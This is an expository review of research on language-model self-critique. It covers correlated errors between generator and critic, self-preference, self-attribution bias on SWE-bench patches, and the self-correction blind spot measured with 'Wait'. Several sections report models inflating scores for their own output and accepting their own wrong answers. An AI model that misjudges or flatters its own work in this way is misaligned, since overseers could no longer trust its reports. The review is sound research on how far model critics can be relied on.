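Self-critique fails here partly because an easy check can still have many steps, and a correct solution passes only if the critic gets every step right. One of the test graphs had 17 links. A critic that misjudges one link in 20 would pass only 42 percent of that graph's correct colourings, because 0.95 to the power of 17 is 0.42. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake on 72 of 100 correct colourings, claiming that two points of the same colour were linked when they weren't. Computer scientists call the task easy because a program can read a list of links without error, but GPT-4 did not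 read the list reliably enough to benefit from critiquing its own answers.

The review prompt was also a problem in the Game of 24. It asked for the value of the expression and a verdict and told GPT-4 to write nothing else, so the model had no room to work through the arithmetic. GPT-4 was especially bad at judging its own expressions. Only 100 of the expressions it was tested on were its own, and most of the test consisted of correct solutions, altered versions of them and random combinations. Assuming that all the altered and random expressions were wrong, the published totals imply that GPT-4 accepted 25 of its own 71 wrong expressions, or 35 percent, but only about 10 percent of the other wrong ones. At the 35 percent rate, the loop would stop on a wrong answer after about three attempts.

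When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a verdict, it accepted only 0.2 percent of wrong expressions and rejected 4.3 percent of right ones. The self-critique loop then solved 32 of the 100 puzzles instead of three. That is close to the 38 it solved with the program's feedback, and far above the six that a majority vote over 15 answers got right. However, each check used 17 times as many output tokens. The critic also had room to reason before responding, which the generator lacked because the first prompt told GPT-4 to write its answer first.

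Step-by-step checking did not improve the loop's results on the other tasks. GPT-4 still rejected 60 percent of correct colourings, and the loop solved none of the colouring problems. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 7.6 percent of wrong plans, down from 18.6 percent, but rejected 23.9 percent of correct ones, up from 15.5 percent, and the loop's score fell from 55 to 53.

Stechly and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that self-critique should work because checking is easier than solving. They argue that computational complexity describes algorithms, and should be irrelevant to a language model to the extent that the model retrieves approximate matches from its training data. The arithmetic result limits this argument, because GPT-4 followed the checking procedure almost without error on a task it could rarely solve, once the prompt allowed it to write out the steps.

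Theory also suggests that a model can become good at checking answers without becoming good at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers models trained to score right answers above wrong ones, where the score depends on how much training has raised the probability of each answer. It proves that such a model can become a reliable checker while its probability of producing a right answer rises by no more than a constant factor, so a probability that started close to zero can stay there. The theorem covers models trained as checkers, so it doesn't show whether a prompt alone can make a model check reliably.

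### Newer models and more careful checks

Blocksworld has since become one of the better cases for self-critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the critic the rules of the domain and told it to check the preconditions of each action in turn (for example, a block must have nothing on top of it before the hand can pick it up) and work out the resulting state. If the model found a fault, the plan and the criticism went into the next prompt, for up to ten rounds. On problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 68 to 89.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a harder set with up to seven blocks, Gemini rose from 57.2 to 79.5 percent.

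A model seems to need both instructions on how to check and the ability to carry out the check. With the instructions, Gemma-2 27B, a smaller open model, improved a little on a delivery-planning task and not at all on Blocksworld. GPT-4 also did not improve when asked to check Blocksworld plans step by step, although its instructions were different. The loop ran for up to ten rounds but was compared with a single answer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

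Stav and colleagues tested the idea on a wider range of tasks, using five models and six benchmarks. Their SAT set had 234 problems, all of which had a solution. They split BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, into open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They also used multiple-choice questions without images from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. The other three benchmarks were the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. They ran all models at temperature 0.

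On SAT and the games, the model reviewed its answer and kept or replaced it in a single second call. On BBEH and HLE, it wrote a critique in the second call and revised its answer in a third. For the BBEH critique, the model was told not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to flag an error only if it could name a specific one. In Wordle and Hangman, the review prompt described the model's own guess as another player's suggestion.

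The table gives scores before and after revision. They are percentages except for Wordle, where the best possible score is 1, and Codenames, where it is 3.

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open-ended | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
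| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

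(The last column combines two models. Google withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro partway through, so Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the results for HLE, Wordle and Hangman.)

On SAT, every model improved, and revision rarely made a right answer wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 42 of its 57 wrong assignments and kept all 177 right ones. For any model, revision made right answers wrong on at most 2.1 percent of all items. The worst case was Mistral Large, which lost five of its 81 right answers (about 6 percent) but corrected half of its 153 wrong ones.

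The same Claude model had very different rates on the multiple-choice BBEH questions. Revision turned right answers wrong on 13.25 percent of all items, the highest figure in the study. Only 35 percent of the model's first answers were right, so the damage rate was 38 percent. By the break-even formula, the model had to repair more than 20.4 percent of its wrong answers for revision to raise its accuracy, and it repaired 19.6 percent. On HLE, 17 of its 22 right answers turned wrong, while 22 of its 178 wrong answers turned right. Its second answer was right 23 percent of the time after a right first answer and 12 percent of the time after a wrong one, so a right first answer only weakly predicted a right second one.

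To test whether ease of checking explains such differences, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy each BBEH task is to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to have larger average gains from self-correction (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order). Tasks rated as needing more reasoning also tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.54. On film recommendation, which was rated low on both, self-correction lowered the score by 4.3 points.

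But the pattern is weak, and it rests on only 23 tasks. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a below-average rating for verifiability. Checking the final answer to such a puzzle can mean solving it again, so the second pass may have helped by giving the model another attempt at the reasoning. Completing sequences of brackets had the highest rating for verifiability but gained only 3.1 points.

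In Codenames, the model has no rule for checking its answer. It gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys, and whether the clue is good depends on how the partner reads it. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7 percent of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues attribute the drop to this near-constant replacement. But that can't fully explain it, because replacing clues does harm only if the new ones are worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85 percent of its clues and improved.

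The study did not compare self-correction with other ways of using the same computation, such as drawing several answers or letting the model work longer on its first. Asking again is unlikely to explain the improvement on SAT, since a new answer drawn from the same distribution would on average be right as often as the first. A longer first attempt is a more plausible alternative, because the review prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one and the first prompt did not. Stav and colleagues checked that the review prompt added no facts or constraints, but it did add a method. A model told to check every clause before answering might have reached much the same score in one call.

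Even with that reservation, the results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that self-critique adds nothing. On SAT, models found and fixed a large share of their own errors without outside feedback, and they rarely made right answers wrong. The claim is more plausible for questions like those in HLE, where the critic has no clauses to check and needs the same knowledge that the generator needed to answer.

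## The critic shares the generator's knowledge and errors

A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will put that date in its answer. When it reviews the answer, it checks the date against the same faulty memory and finds nothing wrong. Tayal and colleagues explain failed self-correction this way. If the critic's mistakes were random, a review would still catch many wrong answers. But because the same weights produce both the answer and the critique, the critic's mistakes should cluster on the questions the generator got wrong, which are the only ones that need correcting.

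Let p₁ be the probability that the generator gets a question wrong, p₂ the probability that the critic would get it wrong, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. Both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to two models that judge the same claims, but the formula holds for any two sources of error. Suppose the generator and critic each get 40 percent of questions wrong. If their errors are uncorrelated, both fail on 16 percent of questions, so the critic can catch at most 60 percent of the generator's errors. At a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 28 percent, and the critic can catch at most 30 percent of the errors. At a correlation of 1, it can catch none.

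### How little a lenient verdict tells

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and its critic accepts 85 percent of the right answers and 71 percent of the wrong ones. The 85 percent is an assumption. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 71 percent as the average measured on questions about medical images. Out of 1,000 answers, the critic accepts 510 of the 600 right ones and 284 of the 400 wrong ones. So 64 percent of the accepted answers are right (510 of 794), compared with 60 percent of all answers before the review.

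With h for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as before, the information that the verdict V gives about whether the answer is correct (Z) is

I(Z; V) = h(0.60) − [0.794 · h(0.642) + 0.206 · h(0.437)] ≈ 0.02 bits

Knowing for certain whether the answer was right would provide 0.97 bits of information. If the critic accepted only 30 percent of wrong answers, its verdict would provide 0.23 bits. A critic that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate provides no information, however detailed its comments are.

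The verdict is also a poor guide to what needs revising. Of the 206 answers that this critic rejected, 90 were right. Revising only those 206 raises accuracy only if more than 90 of the new answers are right. The 284 wrong answers that the critic accepted stay as they are, so even perfect revisions could not raise accuracy above 71.6 percent.

### Medical images

Jin and colleagues tested six small open-weight models that take images and text, three of them built for medicine. The questions came from five medical datasets and were about things like which organ a scan shows or whether a finding is present. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh context, with no sign of who had written it. A text-only model graded the answers against reference answers and agreed with a human expert on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

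On average, the critics accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers, and their verdicts were wrong 48.5 percent of the time. They accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

This alone doesn't show that generator and critic share errors, because a critic that approves almost everything would produce the same pattern. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge all the wrong answers that any of the six had given. That produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a regression of the form

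log-odds of acceptance = critic + generator + dataset + own error

with further terms that allow for differences between questions, between answers, and in how lenient each critic is on a given question. The critic term absorbs general leniency: a model that approves most errors gets a high value whoever made them. The generator term absorbs plausibility, because some models make errors that fool everyone. The own-error term applies only when generator and critic are the same model, and it measures how much more likely acceptance is than the other terms predict.

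The own-error term was positive for all six models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If a critic accepts 60 percent of other models' errors, its odds of accepting one are 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept 78 percent of its own errors, and with an odds ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93 percent.

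A model might also favor its own answers, right or wrong, perhaps because their style is familiar. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. The last two columns of the table show how much more often each critic accepted its own answers than other models', adjusted for the same kinds of differences.

| Critic | Own wrong answers accepted (%) | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own right answers (points) |
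|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5 | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9 | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4 | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4 | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8 | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9 | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the six models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when those answers were wrong than when they were right. This difference came entirely from Gemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT. The other three favored their own right answers about as much as their own wrong ones, or more, so a general preference for their own output could explain much of their result. Jin and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism, and that shared blind spots and answer style may both contribute.

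A model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. The regression only partly adjusts for this difference. But the shared-knowledge explanation also predicts the difference, so it isn't evidence against that explanation.

When models answered a question again without seeing their first answer, they rarely corrected their mistakes, which suggests that bias from seeing the answer is not the main problem. In 79.0 percent of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. By a stricter count, only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers (8.3 percent) became right. A critic that works out its own answer and compares the two will therefore usually confirm the mistake.

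Showing the critic which part of the image mattered didn't reliably help either. For 194 cases from one dataset, the researchers marked that part or cropped the image to it. Critics became stricter with both right and wrong answers but no better at telling them apart.

In a further test, the generator received the critic's verdict and explanation for up to five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the answers that were wrong at the start ended up wrong but accepted by the critic, and only 1.5 to 5.9 percent ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent because the process introduced more errors than it corrected.

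These figures probably overstate the problem for other kinds of task. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The review prompt also asked for the verdict before a brief explanation, which left the models no room to reason first. The same restriction had hurt GPT-4's verdicts in the Game of 24.

### A narrower check by the same model

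If the critic simply lacked the knowledge to see an error, no rearrangement of the review would help. Jin and colleagues found one that did, though only to a degree. Their procedure, called MirageCheck, applies to answers that the critic has already accepted and uses the same model throughout:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, which gives a rival answer.
2. Without the image, it turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about something visible.
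3. In a fresh context, it sees only the image and that question, and writes down what it observes.
4. It decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which one came first. If the observation supports the rival, the procedure withdraws the acceptance.

For example, if the first answer places a lesion in the left lung and the rival places it in the right, in the third step the model checks only which side the lesion is on. The rival answer only determines what the model has to look for and doesn't count as a vote.

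An early version of this check withdrew 23.9 percent of the mistaken acceptances and 12.1 percent of the correct ones. On the PMC-VQA dataset, the full procedure cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72 to 40 percent but raised the share of right answers rejected from 15 to 31 percent. At the 60 percent accuracy assumed earlier, 72 percent of accepted answers would then be right, up from 64 percent. So the models could detect some of the evidence against their own answers that an ordinary review missed.

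MirageCheck was much better at withdrawing approval than at producing right answers. In the five-round loop, it kept average accuracy at 41.3 percent, avoiding the loss but barely improving on the first answers. It also took about nine model calls per question. A majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts did worse in a comparison on two of the datasets, but those verdicts were generated at temperature 0, where repeated verdicts are likely to be nearly identical.

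### Frontier models grading their own proofs

Larger models that reason before they judge do much better, even on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By that standard, 58 percent of the steps were right.

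Each of the three models then graded every step of every solution, including its own. GPT-5 accepted 94 percent of correct steps and 21 percent of wrong ones, Gemini 88 and 21 percent, and Claude 98 and 56 percent. If accepting a solution means accepting every step in it, the published rates imply that GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 fully correct solutions and 10 of the 158 flawed ones. Therefore, 78 percent of the solutions GPT-5 accepted were correct, compared with 21 percent of the whole set. By the same calculation, Claude accepted 41 correct solutions and 65 flawed ones, so 39 percent of the solutions it accepted were correct.

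Locating an error was harder than detecting that there was one. When asked directly for the first wrong step in a flawed solution, GPT-5 identified it correctly 63 percent of the time and Claude 26 percent. Repairing a proof requires locating the error, so the solution-level figures overstate how useful these critiques would be for revision.

Self-grading results give only mixed support to the idea that models are especially likely to miss their own errors. Gemini caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's errors were hard for any critic to spot. The generator term in the medical study removes this kind of difference. All three critics found Claude's errors the easiest to catch, so Claude did better on its own errors than on those of the stronger models. Gemini did favor its own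 work when judging correct steps, accepting 93 percent of its own but only 85 percent of GPT-5's.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a proof is still easier than writing one, because each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. That is an easy test to pass, because a critic that accepts every step already scores exactly the share of steps that are right. A critic scores higher if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Claude's verdicts agreed with the experts on about 75 percent of all steps, well above the 58 percent that were right, even though Claude missed more than half of the errors.

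An experiment with gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gives more direct evidence that a model's verdicts on the same solution share mistakes. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts on each solution, and the vote was hardly better than a single verdict. If the mistakes had been independent, voting should have removed many of them. Letting the model reason for longer before giving one verdict helped more than voting. It raised a score that combines accuracy on right and wrong steps from 59.7 to 70.9.

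### How much another model would know

The obvious remedy is a critic with different weights. Lu and colleagues found that models gain little from filtering their own answers and gain the most when the critic comes from a different model family. They also compared numerical representations of the models' solutions and found that critics accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Training for reasoning widened the gap, because it made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking answers from other families.

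Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

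Random choice is a weak baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even models with nothing in common. But the reason for the agreement makes no difference to whether a critic catches the error. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

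In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the critic fails on 70 percent of the questions that the generator gets wrong. Suppose the critic answers each four-option question itself and accepts the generator's answer only if the two match. When both models are wrong, they might choose among the wrong options at random, in which case the critic would accept 23 percent of the generator's wrong answers. If they instead chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, it would accept 42 percent.

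Choosing a critic from another family may also help less than the lower correlation suggests. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true, and compared pairs of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent instead of 9.8. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. The formula at the start of this section shows why the effect is small. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, the two correlations give joint acceptance rates of 9.8 and 8.2 percent, and a slightly less accurate partner would cancel the gain.

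Adding more critics brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 between their errors are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because people also disagree about many of the items and the correct label was the majority view of 100 annotators.

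Other evidence suggests that a model's most consistent errors are often specific to that model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined factual questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its greedy output and in all 15 random samples. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did. Models were also worse at recognising them when judging their own answers, as the shared-knowledge explanation predicts. Yet Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a consistent error.

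That figure and the 60 percent found by Kim and colleagues measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly, and their models could write any answer. A different model is thus more likely to detect a persistent factual error than a shared wrong choice on a multiple-choice test. A second model can also help without writing a critique. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) found that, on a broad knowledge test, a low probability assigned by a second model to the words of an answer was a better sign of error than the answering model's own uncertainty.

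### What shared errors leave unexplained

That the critic and generator share the same knowledge is a good explanation for why self-critique fails on questions that depend on recalled facts. It is also consistent with the better results on satisfiability problems, which don't rely on recall.

Missing knowledge can't be the only reason that critics approve wrong answers. Jin and colleagues asked five models whether a marked region lay to the left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it, and had them judge a proposed answer. The models judged correctly in 48 percent of attempts. This rose to 57 percent when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and fell to 44 percent when it included an irrelevant one. These critics often failed to use the deciding fact even when they were given it.

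Some approvals don't reflect any belief about the answer. Researchers asked Phi-4 to judge, separately, two different answers it had given to the same question, and it accepted both in 73 percent of 255 cases. It also accepted both in 63 of 68 pairs where one answer was yes and the other no. A critic that shared the generator's false belief would have accepted one and rejected the other.

Shared errors also don't explain some of the best-known failures. A critic that knows what the generator knows should approve its right answers as well as its wrong ones, so revision should rarely fix or spoil an answer. This is consistent with *Self-Refine*, where ChatGPT approved its own mathematics, but GPT-3.5 abandoned right answers on CommonSenseQA and GPT-4 rejected correct graph colourings.

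This explanation is weakest when a model leaves an error in its own answer but corrects the same error when a user appears to have made it. The model has the same weights and the same knowledge about the question in both cases.

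## How a model treats text it has written itself

Chat software marks each part of a conversation as the user's turn or the model's. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* uses this to show a model the same mistake in two places. One question asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the planted answer is 3. In one version, the wrong answer follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies. In the other, Tsui puts the wrong answer in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and lets the model continue. In the paper's example, the model told the user that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting the error when it was in the model's own turn.

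Tsui concludes that if a model corrects an error in the user's text but not the same error in its own, it has the knowledge to fix the error but does not apply it. If that is right, self-correction might improve without a more knowledgeable critic.

### The blind-spot rate and the word "Wait"

Tsui measures how often a model reaches the right final answer despite the error, and compares the two positions:

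blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when the errors are its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors and 20 percent of its own has a blind spot of 75 percent.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems with an error planted in the worked solution, and 448 harder maths problems where the errors come from real model-written solutions. Tsui ran it on 14 open models that answered without reasoning at length first. Four of them, from the Qwen3 family, can reason at length, but he switched that mode off. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The table gives average accuracy, including for a third condition in which he added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

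| Problems | Error in user's turn (%) | Error in model's turn (%) | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K with planted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths with model-written errors | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The averages combine very different results. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 percent. Few closed models let outsiders write into the model's turn, but two of Anthropic's did. The average blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's was largest on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7 percent of the errors in the user's turn but only 42.7 percent of those in its own.

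Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words add no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to find the right answers.

This is good evidence that a model can have the ability to correct an error and not use it, but it doesn't test the usual self-critique loop, because nobody asks the model to review its answer. The model has to start correcting an error in its own turn unprompted, and the most likely continuation of a finished answer may be to stop. When the error is in the user's turn, the model gets a new turn, in which it can ignore the suggested answer and solve the problem from the beginning. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of whose turn contains the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. In the self-critique loop, the request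 for a review gives the model a new turn and a reason to look for mistakes, so it may already have much of the same effect as "Wait".

Every answer in the benchmark is also wrong, so the results show how often adding "Wait" leads a model to correct a wrong answer, but not how often it would lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. They therefore can't show whether adding the word to every answer would raise accuracy.

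### Too few examples of correcting oneself

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hold on". In five ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contained none, and the answer at the 95th percentile contained only one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so their examples rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it.

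To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included such corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. On GSM8K, its accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. A small part of the improvement in the ratio came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, as its accuracy after those fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent. More than 98 percent of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than better maths.

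He also measured the average difference in Llama's internal activity between an error in its own turn and the same error in the user's, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. At the strongest setting, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 1.9 to 31.4 percent, compared with 2.8 percent after a random change of the same size. So the way the model represents whose turn it is affects whether it corrects the error, though the subtraction recovered only about half of its accuracy on the user's errors. "Wait" hardly changed the model's activity along the direction of this difference, so it seems to work in some other way. These measurements cover only two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

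### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error is often one the model would never have made. Tsui used planted errors because a model may lack the knowledge to correct its natural errors, in which case its failure to correct them would not show whether authorship mattered. But the 64.5 percent figure depends on that choice, and Tsui warns against reading it as the share of errors that models miss in ordinary use.

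To test natural errors, Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui reads this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of the corrections may have been luck, though, since a model that answers a question again will sometimes get it right. In Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, 8.3 percent of wrong answers became right that way. Presenting natural errors as the user's therefore did very little to help these small models correct them. Most of the errors may well have been beyond the models' knowledge, as the shared-knowledge explanation would predict.

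### Rating code in the model's own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models for explicit judgments and used the models' own mistakes. Each model wrote a patch for a bug from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether it worked. The researchers compared ratings given in the same response as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, and in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

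AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 in the later turn and 0.89 in the same response. Most of the drop came from failing patches, which received higher ratings when they were in the model's own turn.

Telling a model who wrote the code is not enough to produce this effect. When insecure patches were in the user's message, telling the model that it or another model had written them typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more room to reason also made no consistent difference, at least when Claude Sonnet 4 rated the security of code.

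For patches written by another model, the score was 0.99 even when they were in the critic's own turn. This matters for the dispute about planted errors, because text that a model did not write may not trigger the full bias. A test with planted text can therefore make a critic look more reliable than it will be on its own work. Still, a critic that scores 0.92 at separating working from failing code could support a helpful round of revision, provided it acted on its ratings. A bias in favor of its own text should make a model keep its answers, so the bias can't explain why GPT-3.5 abandoned so many correct ones on CommonSenseQA.

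### Recognition and familiarity

Another model's patch in the same place received less generous ratings, so the ratings must depend on something in the text itself and not on its position alone. The model may recognise its own writing, or it may prefer a familiar style without identifying the author.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define *self-preference* as a model favoring its own outputs over those of other models or people, and *self-recognition* as its ability to tell its outputs from theirs. Under these definitions, either can occur without the other. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written.

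All three models favored their own summaries. For some pairs of models, each preferred its own summaries of the same articles, so at least one must have been wrong about which were better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. The models' preferences were weak. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 percent and Llama 2 89 percent. The researchers averaged over both orders to remove this effect.

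To test whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90 percent, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it favored them. But models trained on unrelated comparisons, such as which summary had more vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers take this as a sign that the relationship does not depend on one particular kind of training. It might also mean that training a model to choose between two texts makes all of its choices more confident, which would raise both its recognition and preference scores.

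False labels gave more direct evidence. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the label was wrong. On the other set, and for Llama 2 on both, the labels made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support a causal role for recognition without proving it. They suggest paraphrasing a model's text so that the model can no longer recognise it, and checking whether the preference survives.

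A model can favor its own text because the text is familiar, even without recognizing it as its own. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traced self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Models give higher scores to more predictable text, and their own output is predictable to them because they produced it by choosing probable words. Asking for the critique in a new conversation removes the signs that the text came from the model's own turn, but it doesn't change the text's style or correct any false belief behind the answer. This fits the finding by Jin and colleagues that critics were especially likely to accept their own errors even when authorship was hidden.

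### What happens over ten rounds

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tracks how models score their own output as they repeatedly revise it. It defines self-bias as the average of the model's score for its own output minus the true score. In the main experiment, models translated sentences into English from four languages with relatively little training data, scored their translations from 0 (perfect) down to −25, and revised them up to ten times. A revision replaced the previous one only if the model scored it higher.

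In one Yoruba sentence, a group of four-month-old mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. A human rater and GPT-4 both scored the translation −11. GPT-4's second revision changed "four rats without diabetes" to "four non-diabetic rats" and made a few other wording changes. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0.

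A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, while the human scores did not measurably improve. Bias also grew on mathematics problems and on a task that involved using a list of concepts in a text. In the concept task, the texts came to include more of the concepts, but the models' estimates of their own work rose faster.

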